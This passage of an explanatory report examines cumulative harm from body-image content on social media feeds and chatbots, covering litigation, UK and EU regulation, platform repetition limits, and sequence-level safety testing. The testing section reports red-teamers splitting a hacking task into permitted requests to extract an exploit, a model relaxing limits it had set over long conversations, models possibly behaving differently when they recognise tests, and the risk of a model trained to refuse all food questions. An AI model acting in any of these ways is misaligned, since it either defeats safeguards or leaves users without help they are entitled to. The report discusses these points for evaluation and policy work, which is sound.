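Both companies asked Kuhl to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. YouTube argued that K.G.M. had targeted speech by attacking features such as likes, notifications and curated feeds, according to *Meta, YouTube Seek New Trial in Bellwether in Addiction Liability Case* (2026). Kuhl refused on 9 June 2026. She wrote that there was substantial evidence that Instagram's design had harmed K.G.M. "regardless of any of the content found on that platform" (Insurance Journal, 2026). Her ruling means that the jury had enough evidence to reach its verdict, which does not establish that the evidence would meet a scientific standard.

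Meta filed a notice of appeal on 7 July, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026), and YouTube followed on 13 July. Meta says K.G.M.'s legal theory is an improper way around Section 230 and the First Amendment. An appeals court could overturn the verdict on those grounds without deciding what had harmed her.

The next Los Angeles test case might have produced a verdict on eating disorders, but Meta settled during jury selection at the end of October. Snap then settled during the trial with two teenagers who blamed its design for their depression, anxiety and eating disorders, according to Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026).

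## Rules and platform limits on repeated exposure

A regulator can act on a risk to children in general without having to decide, as a court does, whether a feed harmed one particular teenager. Both the UK and the EU now have rules or guidance on repeated exposure.

### Cumulative harm in British law

The UK's *Online Safety Act 2023* requires online services to protect children from several kinds of legal but harmful content. Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces it. Under the Act, harm can be physical or psychological, and can come from one item or build up. Ofcom's *Protecting children from harms online* (2025) explains that cumulative harm occurs when a child "repeatedly encounters one type of harmful content" or encounters harmful combinations of content.

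Under the Act, repetition counts only if the content is of a harmful kind, and the fifteen-year-old's workouts and recipes don't obviously qualify. The Act lists some harmful kinds, including eating disorder content and bullying. Anything else must qualify as "non-designated content", which means it must present "a material risk of significant harm to an appreciable number of children". The Act doesn't put a figure on "significant" or "appreciable".

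In April 2025 Ofcom decided that "body stigma content" and "depression content" both fell within the residual category, "particularly because of the impact of encountering them in high volumes". The amount children see can therefore help determine whether a kind of content is legally harmful, but the label then applies to every item of that kind, including the first one a child sees.

### From body image to body stigma

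Ofcom originally proposed a broader category, "body image content", in a May 2024 consultation. That September it discussed the proposal with academics and organizations including the eating disorder charities Beat and Bodywhys. According to Ofcom's *Note from expert roundtable on ‘Body image content’*, the category was hard to define and would probably include some fitness content and content that amplifies diet culture or weight stigma.

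The final category covers "content discriminating against or otherwise stigmatising body types or physical features". This would include a video that mocks a fat woman on a beach, but probably not one that merely shows a lean woman there, or most of the fifteen-year-old's 1,800 videos.

The narrower definition is easier to apply, but it fits the research less well. Most experiments on body image have tested pictures of idealized bodies rather than insults, so there is even less evidence on whether the effects of stigmatizing content accumulate.

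Ofcom based its decision on the *Children's Register of Risks*, its assessment of how online content harms children. The register draws on about 550 pieces of evidence from academia, charities, industry, government and Ofcom's own research, which has gathered the views of more than 27,000 children and 13,000 parents. These totals cover every kind of harm, not just body stigma. Ofcom acknowledges that evidence remains limited, including, for example, longitudinal evidence of impact, which a claim about high volumes most needs.

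Acting without proof that the effects accumulate is defensible, because the Act requires only a material risk and good cohort studies take years. But the classification is a judgment about risk, so it isn't evidence of cumulative effects.

### Duties for each category

The Act's duties depend on the category. This table combines a presentation by Lazarus (2026) with an article by the law firm Pinsent Masons, *Online Safety Act* (2026).

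| Category | Examples | What services must do |
|---|---|---|
| Primary priority content | Eating disorder, suicide, self-harm and pornographic content | Prevent children of any age from encountering it, using highly effective age checks |
| Priority content | Violence, hate, bullying, dangerous stunts | Protect children in age groups at risk, with targeted moderation, review and age filters |
| Non-designated content | Body stigma and depression content | Assess the risk and take proportionate steps to protect children in age groups at risk |

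A service's duties therefore depend on whether a video counts as eating disorder content or body stigma content. The service must prevent all children from seeing a video that recommends starving, but it might conclude that only younger children need protection from one that mocks someone's thighs. None of these duties sets a maximum number of items per day or week.

### Ofcom's first statutory report

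The Act requires Ofcom to review how common harmful content is and how severely it affects children, and to report at least every three years. The first report, Ofcom's *Report on content harmful to children* (2026), came out a few days before its deadline of 26 October 2026. Ofcom recommended making body stigma content and depression content priority content, according to EconoTimes' *Ofcom Finds No Significant Change in UK Children's Exposure to Harmful Content* (2026). It also considered the strictest category but did not recommend it. The Secretary of State makes the decision.

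The recommendation doesn't imply that the evidence of harm has grown stronger. Priority content has to meet the same test of material risk that non-designated content already meets, and Ofcom found no new evidence that the severity of the effects on children had changed. Pinsent Masons reported that Ofcom had acknowledged at the start of the review that it might be too soon to recommend significant changes.

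Reclassification would still require services to take more targeted action and Ofcom to publish examples of what counts. Ofcom's *Guidance on content harmful to children* explains that the Act requires such examples for primary priority and priority content.

The report also found no significant change in the share of children who encountered harmful content during the first nine months of the child-safety duties, which began in July 2025. William (2026) reported this finding in *Online safety laws has so far not helped protect children in UK*, whose headline overstates it. EconoTimes notes that the report measured how many children saw such content, not how often each child saw it.

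Ofcom research described in Windows Report's *UK's Ofcom Warns TikTok & YouTube are "Still Not Safe Enough"* found that 73% of children aged 11 to 17 encountered harmful content within four weeks. This figure doesn't show how often each child encountered it, which is a serious gap for measuring cumulative harm. Suppose each of those children had seen 40 harmful items and the new rules cut that to 10. The share would still be 73%, as it would if exposure had doubled instead. Ofcom had asked in its *Call for evidence* (2026) how frequently children encounter harmful content, so it was aware of the distinction.

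The finding has nevertheless added to doubts about the law. On 3 November 2026, the chair of the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee cited it when she asked four people who had helped shape the Act whether it could still achieve its aims (*Uncorrected oral evidence*, 2026).

### The Children's Commissioner's recommendations

England's Children's Commissioner, Rachel de Souza, pressed for stricter rules in February. Her report *A healthy influence?* (2026) examined products that claim to change how people look. In its survey, 54% of children had seen exercise or diet plans for weight loss online, 37% had seen muscle-building supplements, and 41% had seen prescription-only weight-loss drugs, which companies may not advertise to the public.

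Advertisements that each focus on one facial feature can together imply that the whole face is flawed. One 17-year-old girl described the messages as "this will fix your lips, and this will fix your nose".

The Commissioner made four recommendations:

- The government should improve regulation and enforcement of online sales of age-restricted products.
- Ofcom should amend its code of practice to protect children from body stigma content.
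- The government should restrict all advertising to children on social media.
- There should be further age restrictions on what children can see and do online.

Sadie Welch of Pinsent Masons says the Commissioner wants services to act proactively against all harmful content, including body stigma content. Ofcom had named advertising-based business models as a risk but included no safety measure in its code to address it.

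The survey found that 78% of children thought seeing these products had a negative effect on self-esteem. This is an opinion about cause and effect, with the same weakness as teenagers' explanations of how Instagram affected them. The exposure questions asked whether children had ever seen a product, so they didn't measure repeated exposure. Advertisements for many of the products would also fall outside Ofcom's definition, since an advertisement for protein powder, for example, needn't stigmatize anyone. The proposed advertising limits would therefore cover much content that a rule on body stigma would miss.

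The government has since chosen a blunter measure, a social media ban for children. Kendall (2026) announced in *June progress statement* that the ban was going ahead after a consultation. De Souza had already warned that barring under-16s would solve only part of the problem, because older teenagers would still see this content.

### The European Commission's guidelines

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms accessible to minors to give them a high level of privacy, safety and security. In guidelines published in July 2025, the European Commission recommends that platforms prevent their recommender systems from repeatedly showing minors content that could be a risk particularly when seen many times, such as posts that promote unrealistic beauty standards or dieting. It also recommends that platforms rely more on what minors say they want to see than on signals such as watch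 time, and that they let minors reset their feeds.

This fits the fifteen-year-old's case better than the British rule does, because a platform can limit repetition without first deciding that each video is harmful. It also covers both idealized bodies and insults. But the guidelines don't specify how much repetition is too much. They also aren't binding, though the Commission uses them to judge whether platforms comply with the law.

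The European Commission has pursued the design of feeds more directly than their content. In February 2026 it reached a preliminary finding that TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and personalized recommendations breach the Digital Services Act by encouraging compulsive use. TikTok can respond before any final decision. The Commission's investigation of Facebook and Instagram, opened in May 2024, includes "rabbit hole" effects on minors. Neither case is specifically about body image, but making feeds easier to leave would also reduce users' exposure to images of bodies.

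### What the platforms limit

YouTube, TikTok and Instagram had all announced measures against repetition before the Commission issued its guidelines. The table is based on the companies' own announcements.

| | YouTube | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it counts | Recommendations of videos that compare physical features or idealize certain body types, weights or fitness levels | Similar videos shown close together, for example about extreme dieting or fitness | Posts of one type that a teenager views on the Explore page |
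| What triggers it | Repetition, with no published threshold | A cluster of similar videos, with no published threshold | Repeated viewing, with no published threshold |
| Who is covered | Teenagers | Users of the "For You" page | Teenagers |
| Published results | No figures | A statement that US viewers saw fewer such videos at a time, without figures | One in five teenagers who saw the prompt switched topics |

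YouTube introduced its limit in the US in November 2023 and extended it to other countries in 2024. Its advisers had warned that teenagers are more likely than adults to form negative beliefs about themselves when they repeatedly see messages about ideal standards. The limit depends on YouTube knowing which viewers are teenagers. In 2025 the company began using software to estimate the ages of US viewers, which could extend the limit to teenagers who had given a false date of birth.

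In December 2021, TikTok said it was testing ways to break up runs of videos that might be fine individually but a problem in clusters. The problem it described is almost the same as cumulative harm, but spacing videos out doesn't limit how many a user sees in total. If TikTok never showed two dieting videos in a row, a user who received 370 videos a day, the average in the study of donated feeds, could still get 185 about dieting. Kaplan and colleagues' fitness account shows how much related content a feed can still contain, though not all of those videos focused on appearance.

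Instagram's main protections apply to posts one at a time. Since September 2024, Instagram has placed teenagers in Teen Accounts, which use its strictest content setting by default. Users under 16 need a parent's permission to loosen the settings. In October 2025, Meta said it would use the PG-13 film rating as a guide for what these accounts show. Neither change limits how many permitted posts about bodies a teenager can see. Volunteers who audited Teen Accounts in 2025 still received recommendations related to body image.

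The measure in the table is a prompt that Instagram introduced in 2022. When a teenager keeps looking at one type of post on the Explore page, the prompt suggests other topics, leaving out some that might encourage appearance comparison. Meta's figure of one in five comes from a one-week test, which recorded what teenagers did when they saw the prompt but not whether they saw fewer posts about bodies over the following month.

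To judge these limits, outsiders would need to know the threshold, how many teenagers reached it, and their exposure with and without the limit. None of the three companies appears to have published this information.

### Vague categories

Content about diet and exercise is hard to classify. During the debate over the British law, PoliticsHome reported that influencers often present extreme exercise and very low-calorie diets as health advice. Damian Collins, who chaired the parliamentary committee on the draft bill, replied that an independent regulator should decide what is acceptable, as it does in broadcasting. The regulator would still need a workable definition to apply.

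Ofcom responded by narrowing the category, which left out most idealized images. Limiting repetition may be a better answer, because labeling mistakes would matter less. If a platform mislabels a cookery video as diet content, a teenager sees fewer videos like it, but the video stays available. Someone still has to decide what counts as similar, but Curry and colleagues' experts found that kind of judgment easier to agree on than what is harmful.

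### Freedom of expression

Restrictions on legal content can also suppress art, satire and argument. When Ofcom recommended tighter rules, Baker (2026), of the digital rights organization Open Rights Group, criticized the depression content category, which accompanies the body stigma category. He illustrated his post with *The Death of Chatterton*, Henry Wallis's painting of a dead young poet. Rules on body stigma content could similarly suppress a film or drawing about hatred of fat people.

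In 2025, Ofcom thought educational and academic material was unlikely to count as body stigma or depression content, but accepted that some artistic work might. It also argued that identifying a category of content doesn't in itself require services to act on it. That argument becomes weaker if the government makes body stigma content priority content, since the change is meant to make services do more. The duties are meant to protect children, but a platform that can't tell children from adults may restrict what both can see.

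### Losing helpful content

A platform that tries to hide harmful content about bodies may also hide content about recovery or body acceptance. For example, if a woman reads out insults she has received in order to reject them, a filter could flag her for spreading them. Losing body-positive posts would matter because they improved women's satisfaction more than fitspiration did in the Italian trial.

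Even a fairly accurate filter could hide a lot of recovery content. In the donated TikTok feeds of people with eating disorders, about 3.3% of videos were about recovery and 0.7% were pro-eating-disorder. If a filter caught 90% of the pro-eating-disorder videos and wrongly caught 10% of the recovery videos, it would hide about 63 pro-eating-disorder videos and 33 recovery videos in every 10,000. About a third of the hidden videos would therefore be recovery content.

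Ofcom shares some of this concern. According to Slaughter and May's *Lessons in online safety*, Ofcom worries that "over moderation" is making harmless content inaccessible to children, and it intends to raise this with the platforms involved. But exempting every post with a recovery hashtag would let through many that also contain material that could reinforce an eating disorder.

A limit on repeated exposure to eating disorder topics would keep recovery videos available, but it could still restrict access for the people who want them most. Someone who watches these videos every evening would reach the limit sooner than a casual viewer. Platforms could count recovery content separately or let users choose to keep receiving it. People who know the subject would need to check either option regularly.

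## Testing sequences of outputs instead of single outputs

To check whether a platform limits repeated exposure, testers have to look at everything one user received, but most safety testing looks at one output at a time.

### How per-output evaluation works

On a feed, the main tool is a policy classifier, software that estimates how likely a post is to break a particular rule. The platform removes posts that score very high and sends doubtful ones to human reviewers. To find out how much slips through, the company takes a random sample of views, has reviewers check the posts, and calculates

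prevalence = rule-breaking views / all views

If five views in a sample of 10,000 were of rule-breaking posts, the prevalence would be 0.05%. Counting views rather than posts gives more weight to posts that many people saw.

Developers of language models test prompts in much the same way. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes tests of Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards. Testers send the model harmful requests as single messages, in 16 policy areas and seven languages, and count the replies that don't help with the harm. They also send sensitive but legitimate questions to check whether the model refuses too often. On disordered eating, the harmful requests include calorie targets below safe thresholds and ways to hide food restriction. The legitimate questions cover nutrition, recovery and body image.

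Single-output tests suit explicit pro-eating-disorder material. A video that recommends starving is harmful by itself, and so is a reply that explains how to hide skipped meals from a parent. A reviewer can recognize either without knowing the user's history. The tests are also easy to repeat before each release, and every failure is a specific output that engineers can examine. Sequence-level evaluation can't replace these tests, because instructions for hiding an illness can do damage the first time someone reads them.

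Platforms often moderate content late. Li and colleagues cite research that found more than 70% of moderation decisions on YouTube and Pinterest came over 30 days after the content appeared.

### 18,000 permitted posts

Meta's internal study of teenagers on Instagram provides figures for what this approach misses. Reuters reported what share of the posts they saw was "eating disorder adjacent", a category Instagram permits, but not the totals. The table therefore assumes that each teenager saw 200 posts a day for 90 days, or 18,000 posts. It compares teenagers who often felt bad about their bodies after using the app with the others.

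| | Often felt bad (223) | Others (926) | All (1,149) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of posts | 10.5% | 3.3% | 4.7% |
| Posts in 90 days | 1,890 | 594 | about 845 |

A classifier could correctly pass all 1,890 posts, and none would count toward the prevalence of rule-breaking content. Tracking the platform-wide average for the permitted category would not help much either. The average of 4.7% describes neither group, and it can stay the same while exposure becomes more concentrated. If the share rose to 20% for the 223 teenagers and fell to 1% for the rest, the average would still be 4.7%, but each of the 223 would see 3,600 such posts.

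Meta's existing tools could not have counted these posts. According to the Oman Observer's *Meta study*, the tools missed 98.5% of the "sensitive" content that the researchers flagged, because Meta had designed them to find violations. This didn't surprise Meta's researchers, since work on new detection software had only just begun. If the tools missed the same proportion of eating-disorder-adjacent posts, they would have found about 28 of the 1,890. A platform therefore has to label permitted content before it can measure sequences.

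Evaluators also have to decide which categories to add together. Other kinds of content, which Meta classed as mature themes, risky behavior, harm and cruelty, and suffering, made up 27% of the feeds of the teenagers who felt bad, compared with 13.6% for the others. A measure that counted only content about bodies and dieting would miss any harm from the combination.

### Measures of a whole feed

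The simplest sequence-level measure is each user's share of appearance-focused content. Let h be 1 for a post that is appearance-focused and 0 for one that isn't, and let N be the number of posts the user saw:

s = (h₁ + h₂ + … + h_N) / N

To find concentrated exposure, a platform can then look at the upper tail, for instance

T = average of s among the 1% of users with the highest shares

In Meta's study, the 223 teenagers with the highest shares must have averaged at least 10.5%, because no other group of 223 can have a higher average. Their average could be much higher, since some teenagers with very high shares may have felt fine.

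Even a cumulative measure can hide the tail if it pools users. Li and colleagues, in their simulation on YouTube, calculated

cumulative exposure = harmful recommendations to all users in all rounds / all recommendations to all users in all rounds

For Meta's teenagers, this formula would again give 4.7%. Li and colleagues also plotted each simulated user's exposure, and a platform would need this per-user measure.

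The choice between counting people and counting messages matters for chatbots too. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* estimated that 0.01% of messages contained possible signs of psychosis or mania, but that 0.07% of users showed such signs in a given week, a rate seven times as high for the same traffic.

Order requires a separate measure, such as the longest run:

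L = largest number of consecutive posts with h = 1

If 10.5% of posts are appearance-focused and their order is random, the longest run of them in a day of 200 posts will usually be two and seldom more than three. A run of eight would therefore suggest that the system clusters them. But a platform could reduce the longest run to one by putting an unrelated post after every appearance-focused one. The highest share of appearance-focused posts in any stretch of 20 is harder to game this way.

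With test accounts, auditors can also measure how strongly a feed responds to interest:

G = s after watching − s after skipping

For Kaplan and colleagues' fitness account, G was 38% − 1.5%, or 36.5 percentage points. This measures the response to sustained interest rather than to a single long look.

Recovery time covers the opposite case, in which a user has had enough:

R = number of posts between pressing "Not Interested" and the start of the first stretch of 50 in which s is within 2 points of a new account's

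The values 50 and 2 are arbitrary, so auditors should fix them in advance. R shows whether the topic disappeared at once or faded over dozens of videos, which the average share after pressing the button can't show. Auditors should also continue the test after the feed recovers, to catch relapses like those Kaplan and colleagues found.

### Conversations, return visits and sets of images

For chatbots, the nearest equivalent is a multi-turn test. Anthropic's policy experts describe an imaginary user's personality, goals and tactics, and an older Claude model plays that user. The tested model passes only if it behaves appropriately throughout the conversation. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) also describes tests with simulated users who react to the model's replies, but it reports the share of individual replies that comply with OpenAI's policies.

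The share of replies a model gets right is easy to confuse with the share of conversations it gets entirely right. A model that gets 95% of replies right will get only about 60% of ten-reply conversations entirely right if failures are independent (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). In practice, failures probably cluster in difficult conversations, which would make the gap smaller.

Clinicians can also write the conversations. According to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026), Mpathic tested six major models on suicide and eating disorders. For the suicide test, 50 licensed clinicians designed 300 role plays of 10 to 15 turns each. The eating disorder test included hints of a disorder that users presented as dieting, discipline or fitness. The models generally handled explicit suicide risk better than less clear cases, which is worrying for a user like the fifteen-year-old, who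 would probably never mention an eating disorder.

A test over many sessions would go further. A simulated user could spread increasingly strict diet requests over twenty sessions. Testers would then put one fixed question, such as what to have for dinner, both to this account and to a new one:

drift = risk rating of the reply after k sessions − risk rating of the reply in a new account

Running the test with the chatbot's memory on and off would show how much of the drift comes from stored facts. Testers could also count how often the chatbot brings up weight when the user hasn't. Comparing each reply only with the one from the previous session would miss gradual drift, just as it would with the edited photographs.

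Cybersecurity testing has shown that permitted replies can add up to something a developer wants to prevent. Trajectory Labs, a firm that tested Fable 5.1 for Anthropic, reported ten sessions in which its testers split a hacking task into defensive or educational requests, all of which Anthropic's policy allowed. In four sessions the testers ended up with a working exploit, though they needed a second, less capable model to complete it. The testers were trying to get around the safeguards, but someone with an eating disorder might get around them without planning to, by asking a series of reasonable questions.

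Image generators need tests of the distribution of their outputs, like Warren and colleagues' audit of body weight. Small samples are enough to find large faults. With 100 pictures, the margin of error around a true share of 27% is about 9 percentage points, so a generator that produced 3% would fall well outside it. A developer could publish the distribution for common prompts, name the benchmark it chose, and report whether the distribution shifts between versions.

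### What the 2025 and 2026 system cards report

Developers describe a model and its safety tests in a document called a system card. In 2025, OpenAI's system card *GPT-5* reported that the company's models now scored almost perfectly on the standard test of disallowed requests, so the test was no longer useful for measuring progress. OpenAI replaced it with harder examples based on real conversations. That October, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* added tests for mental health and for unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT. Anthropic began scoring disordered eating separately from suicide and self-harm with Claude Mythos Preview, according to *Section 8*, a summary of that model's system card.

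The table gives results from the cards of August and September 2026. "Without instructions" means the model ran without the standing instructions Anthropic gives it on claude.ai, its consumer service.

| Test | What the score counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, disordered eating, single message | Harmless replies | 95.69% without instructions, 99.43% on claude.ai |
| Anthropic, self-harm, single message | Harmless replies | 99.30% without instructions, 100% on claude.ai |
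| Anthropic, self-harm, long conversation | Conversations appropriate throughout | 60% without instructions, 94% on claude.ai |
| OpenAI, eating disorders, users under 18 | Compliance with teen standards | 0.808 |
| OpenAI, self-harm, simulated users | Replies that comply with policy | 0.901 |

Neither developer reports a score for disordered eating in long conversations. Anthropic's experts read such conversations and described what they found. When users described bingeing or purging, the new model was less likely than its predecessor, Claude Mythos 5, to volunteer personal figures such as daily calorie needs. It still tended to calculate them for users who were restricting food, mostly to persuade them to eat more. It was also more willing than its predecessor to comment on a user's health from photographs of their body. Anthropic found that its instructions on claude.ai reduced both problems.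 These observations are useful, but without a count they don't show how common the problems are.

The self-harm results suggest that a count over a sequence of outputs might reveal problems that tests of single outputs miss. The same model gave harmless replies to 99.3% of single messages but behaved appropriately throughout only 60% of long conversations. Conversation length can't explain the whole gap, because the two tests use different standards and the simulated users in the conversations deliberately steer towards harm. But Anthropic's reviewers noticed, across several subjects, that the model sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set, and Anthropic lists sustaining judgments over a long conversation as an area for improvement. The 60% figure has a margin of error of 14 points, which implies only about 50 independent conversations, too few to distinguish it from the predecessor's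 54%.

Anthropic describes the new model as comparable to Mythos 5 on single messages about disordered eating, which seems generous. Without instructions, the share of harmless replies fell from 97.88% to 95.69%, so the failure rate doubled from about 2% to 4%, and the margins of error don't overlap. The instructions on claude.ai remove most of the failures, but a company that builds a diet app on the model has to write its own. Claude.ai is also open only to adults, so its results don't describe what a fifteen-year-old might get from such an app.

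OpenAI does test for teenagers, and its August 2026 card was the first to report those results. GPT-5.6 Sol, the larger of the card's two models, scored 0.808 on eating disorders, its lowest score in six categories. OpenAI deliberately chose difficult cases, so the score doesn't show how often ChatGPT mishandles teenagers' questions about food. The previous model scored 0.635, yet OpenAI reports no statistically significant differences from earlier models in these tests. This is puzzling because a rise that large would normally be significant unless the test contained fewer than about 50 independent examples.

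OpenAI released another model in September. Its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model applies boundaries for under-18s more consistently and responds more safely when the danger comes from the wider context instead of an explicit request. A test of disordered eating in long conversations would need to cover that kind of context.

### Whether simulated users behave like real ones

OpenAI's August card gives a direct reason to doubt results from simulated users. With simulated users, GPT-5.6 Sol scored significantly worse on self-harm than the model it replaced (0.901 compared with 0.967), but when OpenAI tried the new model on real users, it saw no increase in undesirable replies. The simulated users may have exaggerated a weakness that real people seldom trigger, or the weakness may be real but too rare for the online experiment to detect. OpenAI said it would keep monitoring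 to find out why the results differed.

Simulated users can make a system look more or less risky than it is. An adversarial one pushes harder than most people would, so it overstates the risk of ordinary use. But it stops after a few dozen turns at most, while a real person can come back every night for a year. It also doesn't get hungrier, more secretive or more attached to the chatbot. Wang and colleagues' simulated users pushed too little, drifting away from questions about eating. And when one company's model plays the user and another of its models answers, both may miss the same problems.

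The simplification is cruder for feeds. Li and colleagues' simulated users chose videos mainly by their position in the list and watched each training video for 30 seconds. This leaves out teenagers who linger on a diet video because of how it makes them feel, so the simulation can't show the feedback loop between body dissatisfaction and exposure unless its designers build it in.

Researchers could check simulated users against consenting people's real records. They would start the simulation from the same point as a real conversation or feed, then compare how often simulated and real users change the subject, ask for something more extreme or stop. If the simulated and real results both show the same version of a system to be safer, the simulation is good enough for choosing between versions, even if it overestimates how often they fail. OpenAI's simulation has not yet passed that test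 on self-harm.

Models may also recognize that they are being tested and behave differently. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish reliability across settings, and that readers should consider the results alongside its findings on evaluation awareness.

### Measuring outcomes after release

None of these tests measures body image. A feed with a low share of diet videos might make people more miserable than one with a high share. To measure a system's effect on body image, companies have to follow real users after they release it.

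One method is to use a holdout group. When a platform changes its ranking rule, it keeps a small random group of users on the old rule for months and compares them with everyone else. Ordinary product experiments often end within weeks, before slow effects could appear. If a platform kept 100,000 consenting users on the old rule and a tenth of them answered a body image survey, it could compare their answers with those of 10,000 users on the new rule and detect an effect of about 0.04 standard deviations. Almost no body image trial so far could have detected an effect that small. The comparison is fair only if the ranking doesn't affect who answers, so the platform would also have to compare response rates.

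A holdout measures only the effect of changing the rule, so it can miss harm that the feed causes under both rules. Keeping some users on the old rule also raises an ethical problem if the company already has good reason to think the new one is safer. In that case, the company should decide in advance at what point it would move everyone to the new rule.

Linked surveys connect a person's answers to their own exposure records. Meta did this once, but asked teenagers how Instagram made them feel. Asking the same people every month how satisfied they are with their bodies, without mentioning the app, would give a better outcome measure and show whether exposure or satisfaction changed first. A linked survey alone doesn't remove confounding, but within a randomized experiment it can show whether body satisfaction improved most among the people whose exposure fell most.

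Fang and colleagues (2025) provide a template for testing chatbots. They randomly assigned 981 adults to use ChatGPT every day for four weeks in one of nine conditions, which combined three modes (text or one of two voice styles) with three types of conversation (personal, impersonal or open-ended). They measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. People who used the chatbot more tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it, but they chose how much to use it, so the link may not be causal. Every participant used a chatbot, so the trial couldn't show whether using one was better or worse than not using one.

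A body image version of the trial could randomize a chatbot feature instead of the topic, such as whether the chatbot remembers a user's weight goals. With two groups of about 490 and a trait measure as stable as the Body Esteem Scale, it could detect a standardized effect of about 0.10. It should include questions about eating behavior, a group that doesn't use a chatbot, and a follow-up some weeks after the trial ends. Researchers would have to start with adults and either screen out people at high risk or arrange clinical support for them.

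Companies rarely publish plans of this kind. Wired-Gov's *Ofcom publishes first post-OSA assessment of the tech sector* (2025) reports that in several of the risk assessments Ofcom reviewed, services did not explain how they would monitor whether their safety measures worked over time. Ofcom planned to ask the largest platforms in 2026 for evidence on how they configure recommender systems to reduce children's exposure.

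### A limit without a safe dose

A company can use sequence-level testing to compare two versions of a feed without knowing how many appearance-focused posts are too many. If the new version doubles the share of these posts shown to the most exposed 1% of teenagers, and they didn't ask for more, that is worth investigating. The lack of a known threshold is still the most obvious objection to this kind of testing, and it is a good argument against a fixed legal limit. A limit of 5% or 20% would be a guess, and the right figure probably differs between people. Outcome trials could later show which levels matter.

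Privacy is a harder problem, because a system that tracks how much diet content each teenager sees could infer who has an eating disorder. That information would be valuable to advertisers and dangerous if leaked. Test accounts can measure growth and recovery time without using anyone's data, and a platform can calculate the upper tail without recording names or diagnoses. It could also limit repetition for all teenagers, so that it never has to decide who is vulnerable. Linked surveys do need sensitive data, which is a reason to survey only people who consent and to delete the records afterwards. Platforms already keep detailed viewing histories to choose what to recommend, so refusing to measure exposure would do little to protect users' privacy.

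Any warning rule will raise false alarms, because fashion students, athletes and people in recovery all see a lot of content about bodies. If a rule caught 60% of the 223 teenagers in Meta's study who often felt bad about their bodies and 15% of the other 926, it would flag 134 of the first group and 139 of the second, so about half the warnings would be wrong. These errors matter little if the system responds by making the feed slightly more varied, but they matter more if it sends a message suggesting that the person has an eating disorder.

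Mislabeled posts are easier to deal with in a total than one at a time. If a classifier catches a known proportion c of relevant posts and wrongly flags a proportion f of the others, then

true share = (measured share − f) / (c − f)

With c = 0.8 and f = 0.05, the feeds of Meta's two groups would appear to contain 12.9% and 7.5% eating disorder adjacent content. The formula corrects these to 10.5% and 3.3%. It can't identify which labels are wrong, and it corrects the group figures only if the classifier makes errors at the same rate in both groups.

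Critics can also object that trial results would arrive too late. OpenAI updated its default ChatGPT model in May and June 2026 and replaced it in August, so the product would have changed during a six-month trial. This limits what we can learn from a trial of one model, but it matters less for features that persist across versions, such as memory, autoplay or a limit on repetition. Companies can use sequence-level measures as a quick check before release, and run slower trials to find out whether those measures predict harm.

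Companies can still meet a target without helping anyone. A platform could relabel diet videos as wellness, or replace twenty mild ones with five extreme ones. A chatbot developer could train its model to refuse every question about food, which would score well on a test of harmful replies but send users elsewhere. Regulators can make this harder by using several measures together, keeping some test scenarios secret, measuring unnecessary refusals, and having outsiders label a random sample of posts. But any measure of content can stop reflecting harm once companies design for it, so at least some testing has to measure how people feel about their bodies and how they eat.
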